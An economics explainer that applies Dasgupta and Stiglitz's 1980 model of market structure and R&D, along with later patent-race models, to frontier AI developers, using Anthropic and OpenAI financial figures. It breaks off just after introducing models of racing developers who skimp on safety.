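# Dasgupta and Stiglitz on market structure and innovation, applied to the race among frontier AI developers

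## How does the model determine the number of firms and their research spending together?

*Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (The Economic Journal, June 1980), examines how the structure of an industry, especially the number of firms in it, relates to the research those firms do. Economists had long asked whether a few large firms innovate more than many small ones. Dasgupta and Stiglitz argued that, except in the short run, the same process determines both the number of firms and their research spending, so neither is simply the cause of the other.

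Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 model determines the number of firms instead of taking it as given. This is relevant to the frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability available. They are few and spend heavily on research, and people who argue about whether competition among them is good or bad often treat their number as fixed from outside. The paper itself does not cover artificial intelligence or research that harms outsiders.

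### The dispute before 1980

The best-known case for large firms comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950; first published 1942). He thought economists had paid too much attention to price competition between familiar products. Competition from new products and methods mattered far more to him because it can put an established firm out of business. A firm that invests under that threat needs some protection, such as a patent, a period of secrecy, or perhaps a price well above cost. He argued that over decades these practices protect investment that would not otherwise happen, much as brakes allow a motorist to drive faster, even though at any single moment they appear only as high prices and restricted output. If imitators could arrive instantly, few firms would have reason to go first, and he concluded that most economic progress is incompatible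 with perfect competition.

Kenneth Arrow came to nearly the opposite view in 1962, by comparing what the same invention earns in a competitive market and under a monopoly. Suppose buyers take 100 units minus one for each dollar of price, and each unit costs $60 to make. Competing producers sell 40 units at $60. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can license the method to all of them for $10 a unit and collect $400. A monopolist would already be selling 20 units at $80, for a profit of $400. With the new method it sells 25 units at $75 and makes $625, so the invention is worth only $225 to it. The monopolist gains less because it saves on fewer units and because part of its new profit replaces profit it already had. If the invention instead cuts the cost to $10, the inventor facing competitive producers earns $2,025 and the monopolist gains $1,625, a difference of $400, which is exactly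 the monopolist's old profit.

In his comparison, Arrow assumed that the inventor could collect royalties without difficulty and faced no rival inventor. He also took the market structure as given in each case. He granted that a monopolist might capture the returns from an invention more completely than a competitive firm could, and he thought that even competitive markets would do too little research.

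Much of the later empirical work tested across industries whether concentration, meaning how few firms share an industry, raised or lowered research spending. Schumpeter's writing supports that approach less than his reputation suggests. He wrote that large firms "largely create what they exploit", and he complained that his colleagues studied how existing industrial structures operate when they should have been asking where those structures come from. Dasgupta and Stiglitz are closer to him on this point than that empirical work was. In their account, concentration and research spending both depend on more basic factors: demand for the product, the technology of research, the capital market in which firms borrow, and patent law.

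### The ingredients

The simplest model in the paper describes an industry with one product, which any number of firms could make. Demand follows

p = σQ^(−ε)

where p is the price and Q the industry's total output. Sigma (σ) measures the size of the market. Epsilon (ε) is the inverse of the price elasticity of demand, so a high value means that buyers respond little to price. When ε is 1, a one percent rise in price loses one percent of sales and total revenue stays the same whatever the price. When ε is 2, the same rise loses only half a percent of sales.

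Research lowers the cost of making each unit:

c = βx^(−α)

Here x is one firm's research spending, c is its unit cost, and beta (β) sets the general level of costs. Alpha (α) is the percentage fall in unit cost from a one percent rise in x. With α at 0.25, a firm that doubles its research spending cuts its unit cost by about 16 percent.

This version of the model has no uncertainty, so a firm that spends x on research always gets the unit cost that corresponds to x. The paper covers the speed and riskiness of research in separate models. A firm learns nothing from its rivals' research. It keeps its own discoveries, but no patent stops another firm from paying to achieve the same cost reduction independently.

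Each firm chooses its output and research budget to maximise its profit, which is sales revenue minus the costs of production and research. It takes its rivals' choices as fixed, which is called the Cournot assumption. Entry is free, so any firm may join the industry if it expects a profit.

### Solving for the number of firms

With n identical firms, each makes Q/n units. Its best choice of output satisfies

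p(1 − ε/n) = c

Selling one more unit earns a firm the price p but slightly lowers the price of everything it already sells. A firm with a small market share bears little of that loss, so it expands until the price is close to cost, while a firm with a large share stops earlier. Each firm stops when the extra revenue from one more unit equals its unit cost c, which gives a margin of (p − c)/p = ε/n.

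The best choice of research satisfies

αcQ/n = x

Raising its research spending, x, by one percent cuts a firm's production cost, cQ/n, by α percent. The firm raises x until the extra spending equals the saving. It therefore spends α dollars on research for every dollar it spends on production. A firm with more output does more research because each cost saving applies to more units.

The last equation is the zero-profit condition. If firms earned a profit after paying for research, others would enter, so entry continues until revenue just covers both kinds of cost:

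(p − c)Q/n = x

Three equations now settle n, x and Q. The research condition lets us replace x in the zero-profit condition by αcQ/n, which leaves p − c = αc, or

price/cost = 1 + α

Price stays above unit cost even with free entry, because the margin has to pay for the research. It follows that the margin as a share of price is α/(1 + α). The output condition set the same share equal to ε/n, so

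n = ε(1 + α)/α

Research intensity, written Z, is the share of the industry's sales revenue that goes on research. With zero profit the whole margin goes on research, and therefore

Z = α/(1 + α)

Concentration in an industry of n identical firms is 1/n. Putting the last two results together gives

1/n = Z/ε

This last equation shows how the earlier empirical work could go wrong. Suppose several industries have ε equal to 1 and differ only in α, which measures how much they can benefit from research. Where α is 0.1, there are 11 firms and research takes 9 percent of revenue. Where α is 0.25, there are 5 firms and it takes 20 percent, and where α is 0.5, there are 3 firms and it takes 33 percent. Concentration and research intensity rise in perfect proportion across these industries because richer opportunities for research increase both. An economist who plotted the two might wrongly conclude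 that mergers promote research. If the industries differed only in ε, the plot would show no relationship, since ε changes the number of firms but not research intensity.

### Why a larger market does not bring more firms

The formula for n does not contain sigma, so doubling the size of the market does not change the number of firms. A larger market would have room for more firms if each needed a fixed sum to set up, but the only overhead in this model is research, and firms choose how much of it to do. When the market grows, each firm sells more, so a given cut in unit cost saves it more money and it spends more on research. The overhead that a newcomer must match therefore grows with the market, leaving no room for an extra firm.

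When ε is 1, doubling the industry's revenue doubles each firm's research spending. For other values, spending per firm still rises with σ, but not proportionally. This rise is more robust than the finding that the number of firms stays exactly the same, which depends partly on the convenient formulas for demand and cost. Vives (2008), in *Innovation and Competitive Pressure*, studied a wider range of market structures and forms of competition and found that a larger market raises cost-reducing research per firm but may either increase or decrease the number of product varieties.

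### Five firms and a planner

Suppose ε is 1, α is 0.25 and the industry's revenue is 100. Free entry then leads to 1 × 1.25/0.25 = 5 firms. Each has revenue of 20, spends 16 on production and 4 on research, and makes no profit. The industry's total research spending is 20. If a sixth firm entered, each firm would have revenue of 16.7 and costs of 17.4, so all six would lose money.

To compare this outcome with the best use of the same technology, economists imagine a social planner, an authority that chooses output and research to maximise the benefit to buyers minus all costs. The planner runs one research programme and lets every plant use the results. It sells at unit cost, so the whole revenue of 100 pays for production. By the same rule as before, it spends a quarter of the production bill, or 25, on research. It has to raise that 25 by some means other than the price of the product,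 such as taxes.

The five firms together spend 20 on research, compared with the planner's 25, but they all spend it on the same discovery. How far unit cost falls depends on the 4 that each firm spends, and the other 16 is duplication. Each firm spends so much less than the planner for two reasons. It applies its savings to only a fifth of the industry's output, which reduces the 25 to 5. And because price exceeds cost, the industry's total production cost is 80 instead of the planner's 100, which reduces the 5 to 4.

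If a licensing rule bars entry and holds the industry at two, three or four firms, the zero-profit condition no longer applies, but the output and research conditions still do. With these numbers, they imply that each firm spends 25(n − 1)/n² on research. The table sets β to 1 so that it can also show unit cost and price.

| Firms | Research per firm | Total research | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
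|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 16.7 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| 4 | 4.69 | 18.75 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 1.56 |
| 5 (free entry) | 4.00 | 20.0 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Planner, one programme | 25.00 | 25.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −25 |

With more firms, total research spending rises but each firm makes less progress. The total rises because competition lowers margins, so production and research both take a larger share of the same revenue. Each firm spends less because it makes fewer units that could benefit from a discovery. Whether competition increases research therefore depends on whether one measures the industry's total spending or the quality of the technology that any firm achieves.

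The rows also show that the cross-industry plot would be a poor guide for a regulator. Among the industries described earlier, the one with three firms spends 33 percent of its revenue on research. A regulator who cut this five-firm industry to three firms to reach that share would instead see research spending fall from 20 percent of revenue to 16.7 percent.

As firms are added, each makes less progress and unit cost rises, but margins shrink faster, so buyers pay a lower price. Going from four firms to five saves buyers about 2.5 but costs the firms 6.25 in profit. If buyers and firms count equally, the best number of firms in this example is three, two fewer than free entry brings in.

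The fall in spending per firm as firms are added holds up fairly well under different formulas. In the 1980 model it begins once n is above 1 + ε, and Vives found that adding firms tends to reduce each firm's spending on cost reduction across a range of models. He also found that making rivals' products closer substitutes raises spending per firm, provided that average demand for each variety does not shrink. Since people ordinarily call both changes more competition, a claim that competition helps or harms innovation is ambiguous unless the change is specified.

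### Spending too much and still progressing too little

In the five-firm example, the industry spends less than the planner both per firm and in total, but with other parameters its total can be higher. Suppose α stays at 0.25, ε is 2, so that buyers respond only weakly to price, σ is 100 and β is 1. The formula then gives ten firms. Solving the research condition for x shows that each firm spends 0.26. Together they spend 2.64, more than the 2.26 the planner would spend on a single programme.

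This industry spends 17 percent more on research than the planner would, but its unit cost is 1.40, compared with 0.82 under the planner. Because buyers barely respond to price, firms can earn high margins, which attract entrants, and each entrant sets up a laboratory to look for the same savings the others are already finding. A subsidy split among all ten firms would lower unit cost, but it would pay for each improvement ten times.

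Each firm spends less on research than the planner would for every permitted value of ε and α. The industry as a whole spends more than the planner only when n^(α(ε − 1)) is greater than 1 + α, which is impossible when ε is 1 or less. With α at 0.25, it happens once ε passes about 1.45, which corresponds to a price elasticity of demand of roughly 0.7. A high total research budget is therefore weak evidence that an industry is advancing as fast as it should, because the amount of work repeated from firm to firm can't be inferred from the total.

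### When the solution exists, and how exact it is

The free-entry solution requires

ε > α(1 − ε)

Any ε of 1 or more meets this condition. It can fail when demand is very sensitive to price and research is very productive. Suppose ε is 0.2, so that a one percent fall in price raises sales by five percent, and α is 0.5, so that one percent more research cuts unit cost, and with it price, by half a percent. That extra research then raises sales by 2.5 percent and the production bill by 2 percent. The best research budget rises in proportion to the production bill, so it also grows by 2 percent, more than the initial one percent. Each increase therefore justifies a larger one, and spending never settles. The condition rules out this runaway case. Rearranged, it requires the formula for n to give a number above 1.

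The zero-profit condition is an approximation, because the number of firms must be whole and the formula rarely gives a whole number. With ε at 1 and α at 0.3, it gives 4.33. Four firms would each keep 2.5 percent of their revenue as profit, and a fifth would cause all of them to lose money. The error is small in this case, but it grows as the number of firms falls. With ε at 0.8 and α at 0.9, the formula gives 1.7 firms, which in practice means one. That firm spends 20 percent of its revenue on production and 18 percent on research, and keeps the remaining 62 percent. No rival can enter, because two firms sharing the market would both lose money. Free entry is therefore compatible with very large profits in an industry with room for only one or two firms, and the results for n, Z and the price-cost ratio are most reliable when the formula gives a large number of firms.

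## When does competition make research too fast or too risky?

In the free-entry model, a firm can still use its discovery if another firm made it first. In Section IV of the Economic Journal paper, Dasgupta and Stiglitz consider the opposite case, where the first firm to invent receives a patent and the others get nothing for their research. In that case, spending more on research lets a firm invent sooner.

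### A race with one active firm

A firm that spends x at the outset finishes its research at date T(x), and the more it spends, the sooner it finishes. Because all firms follow the same research path and luck plays no part, the firm that spends the most always wins. Active firms, meaning those that do research, anticipate how outsiders would respond to their budgets.

Suppose T(x) is 40/x years, so that a firm spending 20 finishes in two years. Interest is 5 percent, and the patent brings the winner 4 a year for 20 years. On the day of the invention the patent is worth 50.6, and its value at the start of the race is

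50.6 × e^(−0.05T)

At most one firm can be active in equilibrium. If two firms each spend 20, they tie, and if they split the patent evenly, each makes a profit of 2.9. But if one of them spends 20.1 instead, it takes the whole patent and makes 25.7. At any tie that covers its costs, either firm gains by spending slightly more, and at any other tie it would do better to quit. If their budgets differ, the slower firm wins nothing and would do better to spend nothing.

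The lone firm would like to spend 9.0, which would give it a profit of 31.5. But an outsider could then spend 9.1 and beat it. The same is true of any budget that leaves a profit, so the lone firm has to raise its spending, x, until it equals the present value of the patent, which happens at about 48.5.

| | Research spending | Years to finish | Firm's profit | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
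| Firm protected from entry | 9.0 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 71.1 |
| Planner | 13.1 | 3.1 | – | 72.7 |
| Lone firm facing entry | 48.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 47.4 |

The last column assumes that the invention benefits society by 5 a year forever, which is worth 100 on the day it arrives. A planner weighing that benefit against the cost of research would spend about 13.1 and finish in 3.1 years. The threat of entry makes the lone firm spend 35 more than the planner and finish a little over two years earlier.

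A firm can thus be under intense competitive pressure even when it is the only one in the race, so the number of racers does not measure that pressure. The firm here looks like a monopoly, but it earns no profit, and potential rivals that never enter determine its pace.

However, competition does not always make research too fast. It drives research spending up to the patent's value to the winner, which may be more or less than the planner would spend. In this example, a patent lasting a little over four years would produce the planner's pace, and a shorter one would make research too slow.

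### What keeps the pressure on

The lone firm spends 48.5 only because outsiders could match it. If outsiders were half as productive, needing 80/x years to finish, the most one could spend without losing money would be 46.4, which would let it finish in 1.7 years. The lone firm could match that date by spending 23.2 and keep a profit of 23.2. Scarce staff or equipment that outsiders cannot buy could give it a similar advantage.

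The result also requires the active firm to anticipate how its rivals would respond. Dasgupta and Stiglitz noted that no equilibrium exists if every firm makes the Cournot assumption that its rivals' spending is fixed. A lone firm that assumed its rivals would keep spending zero would cut its own budget to 9.0, and an outsider that assumed the budget would stay at 9.0 would enter and beat it.

Firms in this model also commit their whole budget at the start, whereas in many races they can watch each other and respond. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, studies races of this kind. In one of its models, two firms must complete a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it learns only afterwards what its rival did. If the firms are level near the finish,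 both choose the faster pace. A firm that falls two steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

This leader is also a lone active firm, but it is under no pressure because its rival can no longer catch up. The pressure on a leader depends on whether a firm that is behind, or has not yet entered, could still take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues found that delays in learning about a rival's progress help keep this possible, as do research stages that a lagging firm might complete first by luck. As the delay shrinks towards zero, even a tiny lead is enough to make the other firm drop out.

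The assumption of a single research path also matters. If firms try different approaches, one that spends less than its rivals may still win, so it has a reason to stay in the race. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, allowed the uncertainties facing rival firms to be partly correlated. As the correlation rises, the number of active competitors falls, but research effort increases only under some conditions. Section IV covers the extreme case, in which every firm follows the same path.

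### When luck helps to decide the winner

At the other extreme, each firm's date of success is independent of its rivals'. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a race in which the first firm to succeed takes the prize. Each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and a larger sum makes an early success more likely. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption, so that a firm pays for most of its research year by year and stops paying as soon as any firm succeeds.

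Let h be a firm's rate of success per year and a the combined rate of its rivals. With a prize of 50 and interest at 5 percent, Loury's firm expects a profit of

50h/(a + h + 0.05) − x

Leaving aside any fixed cost of setting up, Lee and Wilde's firm expects

(50h − x)/(a + h + 0.05)

where x is now its spending per year. In Loury's version, more rivals reduce the chance of winning but leave the cost unchanged. In Lee and Wilde's, more rivals also bring the race to an earlier end, so a firm that decides to spend at a high rate expects to do so for less time.

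The table shows both versions for h = 0.1√x. For example, spending 4 gives a success rate of 0.2 a year, or an average wait of five years.

| Firms | Lump sum per firm (Loury) | Average years to first success | Yearly spending per firm (Lee and Wilde) | Average years to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

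Having more rivals lowers each firm's research effort in one version of the model and raises it in the other. Which version fits a real industry depends on how much of the research cost a firm must commit in advance and how much it can save by stopping when a rival wins. In both versions, the first success comes sooner when more firms take part.

In both versions, when the number of firms is fixed, each invests more than is socially optimal, because part of its gain is a chance of winning taken from its rivals. If one planner ran all four laboratories in Loury's version and valued the invention at 50, each would spend only 0.7 and the first success would take about three years on average. Even if the invention were worth 100 to society, the planner would spend only 1.2 per laboratory. Loury also found that when very small laboratories are inefficient, free entry brings in more firms than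 is best for society, and this still holds under Lee and Wilde's change.

In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Bell Journal of Economics, 1980), Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum, while competition in the existing product market reduces it relative to monopoly. In *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, Sah and Stiglitz instead described a market where the number of firms affects neither the number of research projects nor the effort spent on them, and where total research falls short of the social optimum.

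The Bell Journal paper also shows that an established monopolist may find it worthwhile to preempt potential competitors. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year, and that if a rival wins a patent and enters, each of them will earn 4. The patent is worth 4 a year to the rival but 6 to the monopolist, so the monopolist can afford to spend more to win it. As Vickers recounted, Jennifer Reinganum argued in 1983 that uncertainty about the outcome of research could reverse this conclusion.

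The two papers are easy to confuse because they share their authors, their year and much of their subject. In writing on AI, "Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980)" may well mean the one in the Bell Journal. It does in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a model of competition between developers of a dangerous technology. It also does in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which credits Dasgupta and Stiglitz with the claim that a monopolist will try to outspend its rivals on research to prevent a duopoly. The lone firm in Section IV also outspends potential rivals, but it has no existing monopoly to protect and makes no profit from winning.

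### Project risk and shared hazard

Section III of the Economic Journal paper concerns project risk, the chance that a research project fails and the firm funding it bears the loss. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that a monopolist protected from entry takes too little of this risk. Arrow's example, with the same demand and initial unit cost of $60, shows one way this can happen. A safe project would cut the cost to $50, while a gamble would have equal chances of cutting it to $40 or leaving it at $60.

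The gamble raises the monopolist's expected profit from $625 to $650. For a planner who sells at cost, it raises the expected benefit to buyers from $1,250 to $1,300. If the gamble requires $30 more in research spending, only the planner would choose it. The monopolist takes less risk because it receives only part of the benefit when the gamble succeeds.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz presumed that competition pushes firms towards too much risk. There is some logic to this, because if only the best result earns a patent, a firm that finishes far behind loses no more than one that finishes just behind. A firm that expects to come second therefore has little to lose from a gamble. But they said they could not settle the case of free entry, and in the Bell Journal paper they concluded that a market may produce research that is too fast but takes too little risk. Their 1980 work therefore gives weak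 support to any general claim that competition makes firms gamble, and somewhat better support to the claim that it can make them hurry.

Here, "too fast" and "too risky" refer to economic losses, not danger to the public. In the patent example, the cost of racing is the extra 35 spent on research. An unsuccessful project wastes the money of the firm that chose it. The Economic Journal paper does not model shared hazard, the chance of a catastrophe that harms every developer and the public, whoever causes it. Fudenberg and Koh do model it. They assume that developers who advance the technology raise the chance of an event that permanently ends every firm's earnings.

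An extra developer can raise both the chance that someone succeeds and the chance that someone causes a catastrophe. If three laboratories work independently and each has a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 12.5 percent, and a fourth laboratory would halve it. If each of three developers instead has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3 percent, and a fourth developer would raise it to about 4 percent. The effect of an extra developer depends on where the hazard comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced developer's technology matters, so a developer that stays behind adds no hazard directly, though it may still affect how far the leader advances its technology.

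## How well does the model describe frontier AI developers?

Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, tested the free-entry model on 20 American manufacturing industries, using data from 1963, 1967 and 1972. They first extended the model so that firms could advertise and one firm's research could lower its rivals' costs (a spillover). The 1980 model is the special case without advertising or spillovers.

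In the extended model, concentration equals spending on research and advertising, as a share of sales, divided by ε. If that share is 10 percent higher in one industry than in another with the same ε, concentration should also be 10 percent higher. Levin and Reiss found it was only about 1.6 percent higher. When they removed the constant term from their equation, as the model requires, the figure rose to about 7 percent, but they could still statistically reject 10 percent. Their measures of price sensitivity were rough and explained almost nothing.

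The 1980 model treats research as the only overhead, so it may fit poorly where firms have other large fixed costs. In Dasgupta and Stiglitz's data for 1972, drug makers spent 6.8 percent of sales on research, and their industry was as concentrated as one with 23 equal firms. Vehicle makers spent 2.6 percent, and their industry was as concentrated as one with four equal firms. The model's formula fits the vehicle makers only if a one percent price rise would have lost them nearly ten percent of their sales. The cost of car factories seems a likelier explanation for their industry's concentration, and the cost of data centres may cause a similar problem when the model is applied to AI.

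The model predicted research spending better. Levin and Reiss used features of each industry's technology, such as its links to basic science, to estimate α, the ratio of research to production spending in the 1980 model. Most of these features affected research as they expected, and the estimates of α ran from about zero in textiles to between 0.05 and 0.07 in aircraft, drugs and electronics. Their tests rejected the version without spillovers, but also rejected the common assumption that concentration is determined independently of research spending. The idea that the two are determined together therefore has better support than the formula's predictions for the number of firms.

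Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, reviewed the literature and found that theoretical predictions depend on conditions that empirical studies had rarely taken into account. In theory, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate when an inventor has exclusive rights, but generally weakens it when rivals may make the same discovery independently, as in the free-entry model. He found modest evidence that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods. He found little evidence that high concentration encourages product innovation, and some that competition does. Frontier developers do both kinds of work, making existing abilities cheaper and adding new ones.

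Gilbert also described a more cautious prediction, which John Sutton derived in 1998. If entry is free, each entrant pays costs it cannot recover, and no firm makes a loss, then concentration has a lower bound, because with too many firms the profits would not repay the cost of entry. In the earlier five-firm example, where a sixth firm would push everyone into loss, the bound is one fifth. An industry can be more concentrated than its bound, and Sutton's argument does not determine by how much. On this reading, the 1980 formula gives the largest number of frontier developers the market could support, which may be more than the number that exist.

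### What the finances imply

To apply the model to AI, let x be a developer's spending on research and training, c the cost of delivering a given capability, and n the number of frontier developers. A better AI model counts as a cheaper way of doing the same task. This works less well for tasks that no earlier AI model could do, because there is no earlier cost to compare with. For n, the research group Epoch AI treats five companies as the largest frontier developers in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI.

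In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra described an industry with fierce competition among its leaders, but also with large economies of scale, which they thought might make it more concentrated. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so that cost belongs in x. Running the model for customers is a production cost, which grows with sales and has become more important since 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increased its quarterly revenue from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in the year to September 2026, and most of that revenue came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process.

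The latest figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before its planned public share sale. They show an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion in the second (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion for computing power rented on short-term contracts at high prices and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

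Anthropic had expenses of $34.5 billion and revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Computing and infrastructure made up more than half of the expenses. That category includes both research and serving customers, so it limits the range of Z, the share of revenue spent on research, but doesn't determine its value. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts compute costs for the second quarter at $5.6 billion, or 48 percent of revenue. The table shows how many firms the formula n = ε/Z gives for different shares of that compute used for research, assuming the whole industry resembles Anthropic.

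| Share of compute used for research (hypothetical) | Z | Firms if ε = 0.5 | Firms if ε = 1 | Firms if ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.12 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 16.5 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 75% | 0.36 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

Including researchers' pay would raise Z and lower all these numbers. In the model, an industry that spends half its revenue on research supports 2ε firms, and one that spends a tenth supports 10ε. But the value of ε for frontier AI is unknown, so the table is only illustrative. Several combinations of ε and Z would give five firms, so observing five would be weak evidence for the model.

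Price changes do not reveal ε either. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while higher usage raised it by much more. But some of those cuts came with new versions of the models, so customers may have bought more because the models were better rather than cheaper.

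Timing is also a problem for the model. Z should change slowly, because it depends only on α, which describes the technology of research. Yet by Tully's figures, Anthropic's compute cost about one and a half times its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and less than half its revenue two quarters later. Sales probably caught up with capacity that Anthropic had bought in advance, rather than α changing that quickly.

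OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show an even larger gap. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. If research took more than about 38 percent of those costs, OpenAI's Z was above 1. No equilibrium of the 1980 model has a Z above 1, because research alone would cost more than customers pay. But the model is static, whereas investors cover today's losses because they expect later profits. For example, a developer that spends 15 on research in each of two years, while its revenue grows from 10 to 60, has a Z of 1.5 in the first year but 0.43 over both.

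Anthropic's commitments also depend on future revenue. By the end of September it had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. MarketWatch reported that $69.8 billion of this is due within a year, which is roughly what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Tully found that about 70 percent of the $630 billion in Anthropic's main infrastructure contracts cannot be cancelled.

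These contracts make the industry look more like Loury's race, in which firms pay at the start, than Lee and Wilde's, in which they stop paying when a rival wins. But a failed research project need not waste the whole contract, because a developer can use the computers to serve customers instead or rent them out. Epoch AI noted that SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### Unequal firms

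The developers are not identical. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025 and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth. When firms differ, each firm's margin is ε times its market share. The firm with the lowest unit cost has the largest share and the widest margin, so it can earn a profit while the weakest firm only breaks even.

Unequal market shares also make an industry more concentrated than the number of firms suggests. Levin and Reiss measured concentration by summing the squares of the firms' market shares, which gives 1/n for n equal firms. Five firms with shares of 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 percent are as concentrated on this measure as 3.8 equal firms. The average margin, weighted by sales, rises in the same proportion as concentration.

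AI that speeds up research could widen these differences. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core plan is for its AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In the 1980 model, the effect depends on who benefits and how. If AI makes every firm's research dollar go twice as far, unit costs fall but the number of firms stays the same, because only β changes. If AI raises α, so that extra spending brings a larger percentage improvement, the market supports fewer firms. If one developer benefits well before the others, its costs fall below theirs and it gains market share.

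### Knowledge that leaks

The free-entry model assumes that only the firm that paid for a discovery can use it. Frontier developers keep much of their work secret, but rivals can study what a successful model does. Some companies also release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. It also noted that open-weight models narrow the gap in benchmark scores but don't match the support and integration that large customers buy.

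Spillovers reduce research intensity and increase the number of firms. Suppose, in the five-firm example with ε at 1 and α at 0.25, that half of research's effect on unit cost comes from a firm's own research and half from the industry's total, which everyone can use. Levin and Reiss's equations then give about eight firms instead of five, and research takes 12 percent of revenue instead of 20. Each firm has less reason to pay for discoveries that also help its rivals, so a newcomer has less overhead to cover. Unit cost is still about 2 percent lower than without spillovers, because the firms duplicate less of one another's work.

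How far this applies to AI depends on how quickly imitators catch up and how much they save by copying. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models six months old or less brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. A developer can so earn much of its return before imitators catch up, which preserves some incentive to do research. It must also keep paying for new models, so research is a recurring cost, as the formula assumes.

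Imitators should also be able to skip many failed experiments and use more of their research compute for the final training run. Epoch AI looked for this pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fit the pattern but Z.ai's did not, and Epoch AI considered the evidence inconclusive because it had only three data points.

### Entry at the frontier

Building a frontier model takes a great deal of money and many chips. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but it still held $131 billion, so entry has cost it less so far than the total raised. The cost may grow. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and Tully noted that this includes buying chips in some cases, whereas Anthropic had mostly rented before.

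The leading developers do not control all the chips. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a newcomer has to outbid other users for computing capacity, possibly at short notice. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, but it still paid a premium when demand exceeded its plans.

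Barriers of this kind have the same effects as the licensing rule in the earlier example. They reduce the number of firms and let those that remain earn lasting profits. Each firm does more research, but total research falls.

Companies still enter the business. Amazon, the French company Mistral and several Chinese developers released models in 2026. But releasing a model is easier than reaching the frontier, and growing sales might not help newcomers get there, because in the 1980 model the research a newcomer must match grows with the market. If customers can switch to a cheaper model that is nearly as good as those at the frontier, demand for frontier models becomes more sensitive to price. That lowers ε, which reduces the number of frontier developers the market can support.

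### Money from other businesses

In the model, the sale of the product has to pay for all the research. Google, Meta and Amazon can also draw on the profits of much larger businesses, and may find it worthwhile to do so if AI protects or improves those businesses. Let s be the part of research spending that outside money covers, as a share of the AI industry's revenue. The margin then has to cover only Z − s, and the formula becomes

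n = ε/(Z − s)

If ε is 1 and research takes half of revenue, the original formula gives two firms. If outside money pays for half of that research, the market can support four. The same arithmetic applies while investors cover a developer's losses, but they eventually expect a return. A parent company, however, may accept losses on AI indefinitely if it gains enough elsewhere. Outside money therefore allows more firms, or more research per firm, than AI customers alone would pay for.

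Some of these companies are also Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, and Deutscher reported deals worth more than $100 billion each with Amazon and SpaceX. When Anthropic wins a customer from Google, Google may recover part of the loss by selling Anthropic the compute to serve that customer. Google then has less to gain from cutting its prices than a rival that doesn't supply Anthropic, which could keep margins higher than one would expect from the number of competing developers.

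## Does competition among AI developers raise the risk of catastrophe?

A developer has a financial reason to count only its own loss from a catastrophe, not the harm to its rivals and the public. Economists who have added this shared hazard to models of a race generally find that competing developers go faster, or take less care, than they would if they decided together. Economists disagree about whether each additional competitor makes this worse.

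*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gave an early version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and so can letting teams know more about their rivals.

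### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

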